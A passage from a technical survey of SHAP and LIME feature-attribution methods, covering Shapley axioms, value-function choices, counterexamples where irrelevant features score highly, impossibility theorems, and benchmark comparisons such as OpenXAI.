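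Another reviewer thought local accuracy was perhaps too restrictive. The first reviewer had recommended accepting the paper despite the objections and was satisfied with the revision, but did not explain how it answered the point about the filter. The published definition of SHAP still gives the numbers above.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give an example with a single feature. A person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and a SHAP value of 2. If they read this large positive number as a reason to increase x, they will lower their score. The axioms offer no protection, since there is only one feature and nothing to divide. The slope at x = 1 is zero, and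 LIME's coefficient approaches it if the user turns off binning, centres the samples on this person and narrows the kernel. (Later theorems on feature attribution put this kind of limit in general form.)

Their other example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero as long as any feature is unknown, so the last feature revealed gets all the credit. Since every feature is last equally often, they all get equal shares. If there are two features with values 10 and 0.2, the output is 2 and each feature gets 1. But raising the first value by 0.1 adds only 0.02 to the output, while raising the second by 0.1 adds 1. Equal shares are a fair way to divide the joint effect, but they don't show which feature the output is more sensitive to.

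Kumar and colleagues trace this to additivity, one of Shapley's original axioms, which requires each player's attribution in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's attributions in the two games. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. Lundberg and Lee replace additivity with consistency, but their theorem leads to the same formula and therefore the same equal shares.

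### Two meanings of an unknown feature

Theorem 1 applies to one value function at a time. With a different value function, SHAP produces different scores that satisfy the same axioms. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, credit this observation to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) and to Sundararajan and Najmi (2020).

Most of the argument is about two value functions:

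$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here x is the applicant, X is a randomly drawn person, and S̄ is the set of unknown features. The conditional version averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known values. The interventional version keeps the applicant's known values and fills in the others from the background data, even if the combination is implausible.

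Suppose a model approves all applicants with a high income and no others, and never uses region. Half of all applicants have a high income, and they are the same half who live in the north. For a northern applicant, the model outputs 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and SHAP divides that difference between income and region. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25 because region reveals income. Interventional SHAP gives income 0.5 and region 0 because changing region alone doesn't change the output.

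Kumar and colleagues describe this as a debate about indirect influence. Merrick and Taly (2019) find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot affect the output, but Adler and colleagues (2018) hold that a feature's influence includes the information other features carry about it. That view is useful to an auditor looking for redlining, where a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. The interventional version describes how the model computes its output, and the conditional version also describes patterns among the people the model is used on. If faithfulness means agreement with what the model does, the interventional version seems more faithful in this example.

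The choice also affects a guarantee often cited for SHAP, that a feature the model ignores gets zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that this holds for the interventional version but not the conditional one. Shapley's axiom gives zero to a player who never changes the value of any team. In the conditional game, region does change the value, because it reveals the applicant's income.

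Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version, but KernelSHAP estimates them by assuming the features are independent, so Kumar and colleagues class it as interventional. They class the form of TreeSHAP that uses branch counts as conditional, although it assigns zero to a feature that none of the trees use, because the trees contain no information about it. On correlated data, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP can therefore disagree even without sampling error.

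### A copied column

The conditional version has another difficulty, which Kumar and colleagues demonstrate with features A and B and a third feature, C, that is always equal to B. With A and B as the only players, their attributions are

$$\phi'_A=\tfrac12\Delta(A,\varnothing)+\tfrac12\Delta(A,B),\qquad \phi'_B=\tfrac12\Delta(B,\varnothing)+\tfrac12\Delta(B,A)$$

where Δ(A, S) is the change from adding A once the features in S are known. If C is also a player, they become

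$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\Delta(A,\varnothing)+\tfrac23\Delta(A,B),\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\Delta(B,\varnothing)+\tfrac16\Delta(B,A)$$

A now joins after B's information is known in two-thirds of the orders instead of half, because either B or C can supply it.

A model might approve an applicant only if their income is high (A) and their credit record is clean (B). Each is true of half the applicants, independently of the other. The average output is 0.25, which rises to 0.5 when one is known to be true and to 1 when both are. C could be a second column that records the same credit check under another name.

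| Players for an approved applicant | Income (A) | Credit record (B) | Copy (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| A, B and C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| A, B and C, counting only orders with B before C | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0 |

When the copy is added as a player, every attribution changes, although the model makes the same decisions. Income and credit record had equal attributions before, but now income appears two and a half times as important. Adding the two copies' attributions doesn't restore the original 0.375. In a purely additive model it would, because income's share would stay the same and B and C would split B's original share evenly. If B were a protected characteristic and C a permitted feature that always matched it, two fairness auditors could report different figures for the same model, depending on which columns they included.

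The last row of the table follows a proposal by Frye and colleagues (2019), who use causal knowledge to restrict the orders. If B causes C, B always joins first, and the copy, C, gets no attribution. If the three remaining orders count equally, this does not restore the original attributions for A and B in this example, although Kumar and colleagues write that it does. The proposal also abandons symmetry and makes the explanation depend on how much the analyst knows about causes.

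Interventional SHAP gives the credit to whichever copy the model uses. Suppose one model uses B, and another is identical except that it uses C. The two models give the same output for every real applicant, but SHAP credits B in the first and C in the second. These explanations are faithful to the two programs, but they could badly mislead someone who wants to know what information drives the decisions.

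### Inputs that cannot occur

The interventional version also has to run the model on off-distribution inputs, which are altered inputs unlike anything in the training data. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. Suppose a case has the values 2, 3 and 6. To estimate the model's output when only the first two values are known, KernelSHAP takes the third from a background row, say −0.5, and runs the model on 2, 3 and −0.5. No real case could have those values, because the third would have to be 6. The training data don't constrain the model's output on such an input, but KernelSHAP still uses that output to compute the explanation.

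A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature on real inputs. The models behave differently on the kind of spliced inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look fair.

LIME has the same problem, and on tabular data it is often worse, because it draws each column separately instead of copying from a single background row. It may, for instance, create a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Lundberg and Lee list LIME among the methods that assume independent features. A narrow kernel gives less weight to rows with many changes, but in the three-feature example, changing just one value already produces an impossible case. Photographs full of grey patches and texts with half their words missing raise the same doubt. (So do tests that score explanations by removing features.)

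The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but for every possible set of known features, it needs a separate estimate of how the unknown ones are distributed. For most types of model, that means building a second model of the data, whose errors become part of the explanation. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

### Irrelevant features with the highest scores

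The next results concern exact Shapley values on models small enough to write out in full, and neither sampling error nor correlated data explains them. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares these values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features guarantees the prediction if keeping those features at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

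*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a counterexample with four yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 if x₄ is on and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on, and 0 otherwise. When all four are on, the output is 0, and it stays 0 regardless of x₄ as long as x₁, x₂ and x₃ stay on. All three are needed for that guarantee, since switching off any one of them while x₄ is on changes the output to 1. They form the only abductive explanation, so x₄ is irrelevant.

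We calculate the Shapley values assuming all 16 inputs are equally likely. Three of the inputs give 1, so the average output is 3/16. The table shows the effect of learning x₄.

| Already known to be on | Average output before | Average output once x₄ is known | Change | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| One of x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two of them | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
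| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is 11/64, so the irrelevant feature gets an attribution of about 0.172. The four attributions have to add up to 0 − 3/16, so the other three features get about −0.120 each. The irrelevant feature has the largest attribution in absolute value.

This result violates no axiom. The model does use x₄, and in most states of partial knowledge, learning that x₄ is on makes an output of 1 more likely. The Shapley value reflects that, while the logical definition concerns only what holds this particular output at 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence that the positive sign already shows that x₄ pushed against the result, because x₄ plays no part in keeping the output at 0 or in changing it to 1. They are right that a user who treats the feature with the largest value as the best one to intervene on will pick the one feature that cannot change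 this outcome on its own.

LIME does no better here unless its kernel is very narrow. If LIME represents an absent feature by switching it off, a kernel that halves the weight for each missing feature gives x₄ a coefficient of 0.44 and the three relevant features exactly zero. The relevant features get coefficients larger in magnitude than x₄'s only if each missing feature cuts the weight to less than a fifth of its previous value. In the limit of a narrow kernel, they get −1 each and x₄ gets 0, which matches the logical analysis. The counterexample therefore counts equally against SHAP and against LIME at ordinary kernel widths as tests of relevance.

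The revised version of *Explainability is Not a Game*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, adds a more natural example. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student takes part in. The model predicts one for every honours student. For the rest, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for other arts students, and none for science or humanities students. For an urban honours student in the sciences, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of one. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give Shapley values for this model of 0 for honours status, 0.083 for the urban home and −0.5 for the field of study.

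Honours status gets a SHAP value of zero because its effects cancel out when averaged over all the orders in which the features can be added. If the college knows nothing else about the student, learning the student's honours status lowers the expected number from 1.42 to 1, but if the college already knows that the student is in the sciences, the same information raises it from 0.5 to 1. A SHAP value of zero therefore does not prove that a feature had nothing to do with the prediction.

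How often this happens is harder to establish. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranks first for at least one input. Over all 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, they found 105,184 cases of the first kind and 1,664 of the second, so these affect at most 10% and 0.16% of predictions. They also counted every function equally, though most of the functions look nothing like a trained model.

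*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are Boolean functions whose Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. It doesn't show that these functions are common. Its lower bound for ten features is about 2²⁴⁷ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, though Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds fairly loose. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds initial evidence from publicly available classifiers, which is more relevant to practice than another count of possible functions.

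Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP package's results with exact Shapley values on models where exact calculation is feasible. The two feature rankings almost never matched. Some of the mismatch may come from different value functions, since the exact calculation treats all inputs as equally likely and the package relies on background data.

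### Replies and corrected scores

NeurIPS, the conference that had published the SHAP paper, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose this in the paper and recommend that readers look up the reviews. They and their co-authors have also responded to possible objections, including that the examples use only yes-or-no features and treat class labels as numbers. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues includes a model with a numerical output and two features, in which the only relevant feature gets a score of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.25.

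A more serious objection is that logical relevance is just one thing an attribution might measure. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) generalize this argument by distinguishing several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. The model's output may be independent of the feature everywhere, or only near a particular input. The feature may add nothing to what the other features reveal about the outcome, or it may have no causal effect on it. They argue that researchers should benchmark methods against one another only if the methods target the same sense. By that standard, the counterexamples refute the claim that Shapley values identify the features on which a prediction logically depends, but not the claim that they divide a prediction's difference from the average among the features.

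Yet the critics did not invent that first claim. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who proposed Shapley values for explaining classifiers in 2010 and wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Many users would take "the prediction" to mean the specific prediction being explained.

The critics have since narrowed their position. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. A year later, Létoffé and colleagues attributed the failures entirely to the value function and kept the Shapley formula. They also describe a simple change to the SHAP package that removes some of the problems with negligible slowdown. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a value function based on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, and *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based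 on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) extends this work to the Banzhaf index. The criticism had reached the wider literature by 2026, when the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* listed misleading importance scores under certain model structures among the limitations of Shapley-based attributions.

The sufficiency-based score works as intended on the examples above. It assigns a set of features a value of 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the four-feature model, x₁, x₂ and x₃ then score 1/3 each and x₄ scores 0. For the honours student, honours status scores 1 and the other features score 0.

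But the score no longer measures how far a feature moves the output, or in which direction. For example, a linear model might have two numerical features that vary over the same range, one with a coefficient of 100 and the other with a coefficient of 0.01. Neither feature alone guarantees the exact output, so each gets a score of 0.5, whereas SHAP and LIME would both show that the first matters far more. Létoffé and colleagues allow two outputs to count as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance δ. With a suitable δ, the second feature's score falls to zero. But the user has to choose δ, and the ranking can depend on that choice, much as LIME's ranking can depend on its kernel width.

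## Theorems on what attributions cannot tell a user

The counterexamples so far are small models, each built to expose one weakness. Two theorems from 2022 cover much wider classes of model, and neither supports the claim that SHAP dominates LIME. The first shows that any linear explanation of a nonlinear model fits badly somewhere, whichever method produced it. The second shows that SHAP values can't guarantee a better-than-chance answer about what a small change to the input would do. The second theorem doesn't cover LIME, but LIME has no such guarantee either.

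### Eight methods, one fitting problem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods as versions of one procedure, which they call local function approximation. It needs a class G of simple models, a distribution Z of random changes ξ to the input x₀ (the neighbourhood), and a loss ℓ that measures how far a simple model g is from the black box f on a changed input. The explanation is the simple model with the lowest expected loss:

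$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;E_{\xi\sim Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

For all eight methods, g is linear and its coefficients are the attributions. LIME and KernelSHAP both multiply the input by a string of ones and zeros, so a switched-off feature becomes 0, and both use squared error. They differ only in Z, whose strings follow an exponential kernel in LIME and the Shapley kernel in KernelSHAP.

Other methods in the framework use continuous noise. The plain gradient is the model's slope at the input. SmoothGrad averages the slope over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise, and C-LIME, a variant of LIME, fits a regression to such copies. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from zero to the input, then multiplies the average by the input.

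This framework covers the version of LIME that switches features on or off, not the default version for tabular data, which uses bins and random draws. Han and colleagues also concede that LIME doesn't strictly approximate a model with continuous inputs, because its surrogate takes binary inputs while the model takes real numbers.

### Weight times input

If the black box is itself linear, a linear explanation could reproduce it. Han and colleagues use this as their test of a method and call it model recovery. A method passes if, whenever the black box f belongs to the class G of explanation models, some neighbourhood of the type the method uses makes the explanation g* equal to f.

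LIME and KernelSHAP fail the test when the inputs are continuous. Suppose the model multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. After switching, its output is

$$f(x_0\odot\xi)=\sum_i w_i x_i\,\xi_i$$

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. This is already a linear function of the ones and zeros, so the regression fits it perfectly under either kernel. Each coefficient is wᵢxᵢ, the weight times the input, instead of the weight. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights themselves.

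For the model 3a + 0.5b at the input a = 1 and b = 10, LIME and KernelSHAP both assign 3 to a and 5 to b, while the gradient assigns 3 and 0.5. The LIME and KernelSHAP values are how much each feature contributes to the output of 8, and the gradient is how much the output rises per unit of each feature.

This failure is mostly a difference in units, since anyone who knows the input can correct it by dividing the attribution by the input, unless the input is zero. Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss would also fix it. The problem disappears with yes-or-no inputs, because a feature that is present has the value 1.

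LIME and KernelSHAP lose information when a model's output changes direction between a feature's "off" and "on" values. If the output is sin(πx), it is 0 whether the feature is off (x = 0) or on (x = 1), so both methods assign the feature zero, even though the slope at x = 1 is about −3.14. No choice of weights fixes this, because neither method evaluates the model between those two values.

Even a perfect account of a linear model can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the quantity the model predicts but help the model cancel noise. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference and another records only the interference. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. If the readings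 are 7 and 2, on-off LIME and KernelSHAP both give the second sensor −2. That correctly describes the subtraction, but a scientist would be wrong to take it as evidence that the second reading is related to the signal.

### No linear explanation fits everywhere

Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem starts from the distance between the black box and the class of simple models:

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\;\max_{x}\;\ell(f,g,x)$$

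where ℓ(f, g, x) is the loss at input x. This is the worst error that remains even if one chooses g to make the worst error as small as possible. Now take any explanation g* whose loss is at most ε throughout its own neighbourhood Z₁. The theorem states that there is always another neighbourhood, Z₂, in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

For example, suppose the model outputs x² for inputs between −1 and 1, and the explanations are straight lines. The line with the smallest worst-case error is flat at 0.5. It misses by 0.5 at the centre and at both ends, so d(f, G) = 0.25 under squared error. An explanation fitted very close to x = 0 is a flat line at 0. It is almost perfect there, but its squared error at x = 1 is 1, well above 0.25.

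The proof follows the same steps. Z₂ is the set of points on the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* has its largest error. The error at that input is at least d(f, G), because no simple model in G has a smaller worst-case error.

This result is weak. The second neighbourhood may include inputs that no user cares about, and the theorem gives a lower bound only on the largest error there, so the average error could still be small. If the model is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem doesn't imply any error. The theorem also applies equally to every method, so it can't rank LIME and SHAP.

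Anyone who claims that SHAP is more faithful has to specify the neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues point out that the best explanation is then the one fitted to that neighbourhood. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to copies of the input that keep nearly all or nearly none of its features, and few people would choose that region as the one where they want a linear model to be accurate. The reason to use KernelSHAP is that it divides the model's output among the features by Shapley's rule.

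### The alteration that picks the winner

Han and colleagues tested these ideas on two datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,938 records on 193 countries from 2000 to 2015, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The home equity line of credit (HELOC) dataset, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications, with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks with 3, 5 and 8 hidden layers. They explained the predictions for 100 test inputs.

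The explanations fell into two groups. The first contained the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and the second contained LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input, and occlusion (which replaces one feature at a time). On the linear regression for life expectancy, the first group returned the model's weights and the second returned the weights times the inputs, which matches the algebra.

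The researchers then ran removal tests, in which they took the features that an explanation ranked lowest and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise. If the ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the model's output. LIME, KernelSHAP and the rest of their group did best when features were set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best with added noise. The pattern held across both datasets and all the models, and also when the researchers altered the highest-ranked features and looked for large changes in output.

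Each group of methods scores best on the test that alters inputs the same way the methods do. In the model 3a + 0.5b with a = 1 and b = 10, setting b to zero lowers the output by 5 and setting a to zero lowers it by only 3, so a method that ranks b first scores better on a test that uses zeros. If the test instead adds noise, a method that ranks a first scores better, because adding 0.1 to a raises the output by 0.3 and adding 0.1 to b raises it by only 0.05.

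Han and colleagues had scaled every column in these experiments to run from 0 to 1, so switching a feature off by setting it to zero gave it the lowest value in its column. A test that used column averages instead could have ranked the features differently.

LIME and KernelSHAP were in the same group throughout, so these experiments don't favor either. They do suggest that some comparisons between the two are unreliable. If a user turns off binning in tabular LIME, its coefficients are slopes, which puts it closer to the gradient group. A researcher could then make either LIME or SHAP win by choosing whether to perturb the inputs with zeros or with noise.

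### Equal SHAP values, opposite slopes

The second theorem concerns a question that a refused applicant is likely to ask: would a slightly higher income raise my score? In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at such questions for moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks.

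Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity corresponds to Shapley's additivity axiom: the attributions for f + g are those for f plus those for g. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature's SHAP value then depends only on that feature's own function:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-E\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

SHAP and integrated gradients both have the two properties.

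One feature, x, is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose x is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in the background data, and the applicant has x = 5. The table describes four possible models that all output 5 for this applicant.

| Output between x = 4 and x = 6 | Output elsewhere | Average output | SHAP value at x = 5 | Effect of slightly raising x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 4 to 6 | 2.5 | 3 | +2 | Output rises |
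| Falls from 6 to 4 | 2.5 | 3 | +2 | Output falls |
| Rises from 4 to 6 | 7.5 | 7 | −2 | Output rises |
| Falls from 6 to 4 | 7.5 | 7 | −2 | Output falls |

An applicant who sees a SHAP value of +2 can't tell whether a higher x would help or hurt. The SHAP value depends on the gap between the model's output at x = 5 and its average output, and that average depends mostly on what the model does far from the applicant. A model builder can therefore hold the behaviour near x = 5 constant and adjust the outputs farther away to produce any SHAP value. The same can be done with a neural network, using steep ramps in place of the jumps at 4 and 6. For a model with many features, linearity lets the builder apply this method one feature at a time.

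Now suppose the applicant has a rule that answers "up" with probability p on seeing +2. The rule is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Over the whole class of models, this means that

$$\min_{f\text{ rising}}P(\text{“up”})+\min_{f\text{ falling}}P(\text{“down”})\le 1$$

A coin toss already scores 1. More samples don't help, because the table uses exact SHAP values. The same argument applies to whether the model uses a feature at all near this input, since the builder could also make the output flat between 4 and 6.

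The proof assumes a rich class of models. If the applicant knew that the model was a straight line, they could find its slope exactly by dividing the SHAP value by the difference between x and its average, unless x equalled its average. The proof also assumes that the background data extend beyond the region where the model's behaviour is in question, as they do here.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from SHAP values, not whether the values are correct. All four in the table correctly give how far the output of 5 lies above or below the average. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to describe the theorem as showing that the two are incompatible.

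The guarantee is also about the worst case. A trained network may be much smoother than a model built to defeat SHAP, and the sign of a SHAP value could then be a useful clue. But failure can be common even for a smooth model. If the output is sin(x) and the background covers whole cycles, the SHAP value is sin(x) and the slope is cos(x). Their signs agree over exactly half of each cycle, so the sign of the SHAP value predicts whether the output rises or falls as x increases no better than chance.

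### LIME escapes the theorem without gaining a guarantee

The theorem does not apply to LIME, which isn't complete because its surrogate's output can differ from the model's. In the example, a version of LIME that adds small amounts of noise to x and fits a line correctly gives +1 for the rising models and −1 for the falling ones, which SHAP can't do.

LIME's default tabular version doesn't do as well. With four bins, its coefficient is the average output in the applicant's bin minus the average output in the other bins. For the first two models in the table, the applicant's bin includes part of the high stretch around x = 5, and the output is 2.5 throughout two of the other three bins. So the coefficient is positive for both models, although one rises at x = 5 and the other falls.

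Narrow noise can also mislead the user. Whatever width the user chooses in advance, a model's score could rise within an even narrower region around the applicant and fall over the rest of the kernel. LIME would then report a negative slope even though a very small increase in the feature would raise the applicant's score. To rule this out, the user has to know how quickly the model can change direction, which LIME's coefficients don't show.

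Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend this reasoning to several kinds of explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, last revised November 2026). They assume that a user knows which class the model belongs to and its prediction for one input. An explanation counts as informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. This requirement is mild because the probability of drawing such a sample only has to be above zero.

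A gradient fails even this requirement if the user knows only that the model is differentiable (has a slope everywhere). Bending the function in a tiny area around a point can change the slope there without changing any output on the sample. The gradient stays uninformative even if the user knows that the model is always very close to some straight line, because small ripples can have any slope. It becomes informative once the user knows limits on how steep the function can be and how fast its slope can change.

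Günther and colleagues describe LIME as computing a variant of the gradient, and write that many of their negative results carry over to explanations that can be derived from the gradient. This covers LIME only in the limit of a very narrow kernel, because a wider kernel averages over an area. But much the same construction works for a wider kernel. One can change the model's outputs in tiny areas around the sampled inputs, then make adjustments elsewhere to cancel the small effect on LIME's averages.

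### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks behave like the worst case, using two tasks and networks trained on tabular and image data. The first task was to infer from a method's attributions whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output, which someone seeking a better decision would want to know. The second was to infer whether the output was sensitive to the feature near a given input, which matters to someone checking whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

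SHAP performed close to chance in almost all of these tests, so its failure extends to networks that nobody designed to defeat it. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

This is evidence against the claim that SHAP is at least as good as LIME in every respect, but it covers only two tasks, both about small changes near one input, which is what a gradient measures. A task that involved dividing the gap between a prediction and the average prediction would have favoured SHAP just as strongly, since SHAP is designed for that.

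The experiments also used a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the features and fits a ridge regression. This variant is close to what Han and colleagues call C-LIME, which gives almost the same attributions as SmoothGrad, and far from the on-off version of LIME, which resembles KernelSHAP. The results show that estimates of the slope can answer questions about the slope better than SHAP values can, but they are little evidence about default tabular LIME or LIME with greyed-out superpixels.

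For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again, which is simpler than either method. An applicant who wants to know what 100 euros more income would do can have the bank enter the higher income and read off the new score. That takes one extra query, far fewer than KernelSHAP needs. Checking many features and many sizes of change takes more queries, but each one directly measures the effect of a change.

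### Information that would make attributions useful

In a result similar to theirs for gradients, Günther and colleagues prove that exact SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The values depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the person. A deep enough tree can place every sampled input in its own small leaf, away from those inputs, and assign that leaf any output without changing the SHAP values.

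This holds even if the user knows that the model is a sum of one-feature trees, the kind of model for which SHAP values separate the features perfectly. Collecting SHAP values for any finite number of people does not help either. But SHAP values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

Software for boosted trees normally sets such a limit. A sum of 100 trees of depth 6 can be rewritten as a single tree of depth at most 600, so the explanation counts as informative for a user who knows the settings. But the theorem doesn't show how much that user learns, and with a limit of 600 it could be very little. The definition is also strict in that the user may exclude only models that are certainly incompatible with the explanation. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future work, and they accept that explanations can still be useful heuristics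 for debugging or exploring data.

When two features are strongly correlated, retraining can produce an equally good model that ranks them in the opposite order. Caraker and colleagues prove that, in this case, no ranking of features by overall importance can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. In their example, the main factor in a credit model is income after some training runs and the debt-to-income ratio after others. The core of the proof doesn't depend on Shapley values, so it also applies to rankings built from LIME coefficients.

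*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same group as the work on informativeness. It proves that SHAP values do become informative if the provider also states a region around the person in which the values change by no more than a small enough amount. In one example, a doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a model that predicts heart disease. Most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, so this one is fairly typical.

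The doctor might also plot the SHAP values for age against the ages of many patients, see them rise, and conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if they were older. That inference is valid only if the model is at least approximately additive near this patient. In another of the paper's examples, the plotted values rise with age, but increasing one patient's age with everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot for age alone doesn't show this.

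The proposed card covers the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. For each neighbour, the provider varies the age, runs the model and records the change in its output. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the plotted SHAP values. The doctor can read the plot as a guide to what the model would predict at other ages if the lines are close together, but the card carries a warning against doing so if they are far apart. The warning is based on running the model at other ages, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and the same check would work for LIME's coefficients.

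## Experiments in which the correct attribution is known

Researchers can grade an explanation directly if they know the correct attribution, and the surest way to know it is to build the data or the model themselves. Neither LIME nor SHAP consistently does better in these experiments. LIME did better when researchers treated a model's weights as the correct attribution, while SHAP did better when they used Shapley values instead, and in some tests with nonlinear formulas.

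Most of these experiments follow the same steps. The researchers decide how the features vary and write a formula that turns them into an outcome, such as loan approval. They train a model on the resulting data, explain some of its predictions with each method, and compare the explanations with an attribution derived from the formula or the model. A common measure of agreement is rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the features identically, −1 if one list reverses the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each dataset with a handcrafted model of perfect accuracy, so that researchers know exactly what the model does with each feature.

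### A linear model with more than one right answer

Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding 4 × income, 2 × savings and 1 × years in the job, and each feature has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows one applicant.

| Feature | Weight w | Applicant's value x | Average | w × x | SHAP value, w × (x − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 5.1 | 5 | 20.4 | +0.4 |
| Savings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
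| Years in job | 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 | +3 |

The applicant scores 32.4, and the average is 31. SHAP divides the 1.4-point difference among the features and gives the largest share to years in the job, where the applicant is furthest above average. Income ranks first by weight, because an extra unit of income raises the score the most.

Ranked by size, the two lists are in exactly opposite orders. If the researcher treats the weights as the correct attribution, an error-free SHAP calculation has a rank correlation of −1 with them, while LIME without binning returns the weights and scores 1. If the researcher treats w × (x − average) as correct instead, SHAP scores 1 and LIME scores −1.

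A SHAP value can also differ in sign from the feature's weight. Savings raise the score, but this applicant's savings have a SHAP value of −2 because they are below average. If a feature's values are spread symmetrically around the average, half of all applicants fall below it, so the SHAP value and the weight have the same sign only half the time.

### OpenXAI: the model's coefficients as the target

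In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) fitted a logistic regression to each of eight datasets and explained up to 1,000 test cases from each. They compared the explanations with the regression's coefficients, which they treated as the correct attribution, as Han and colleagues did in their model-recovery test. Seven of the datasets are real, so the true formula behind them is unknown, but the fitted model's formula is known. The table gives the average rank correlations.

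| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Adult Income | 0.876 | 0.319 | 0.215 |
| German Credit | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.122 |
| COMPAS (bail decisions) | 0.981 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.920 | −0.053 | −0.006 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| Framingham heart study | 0.991 | 0.208 | 0.280 |
| Synthetic | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.895 |

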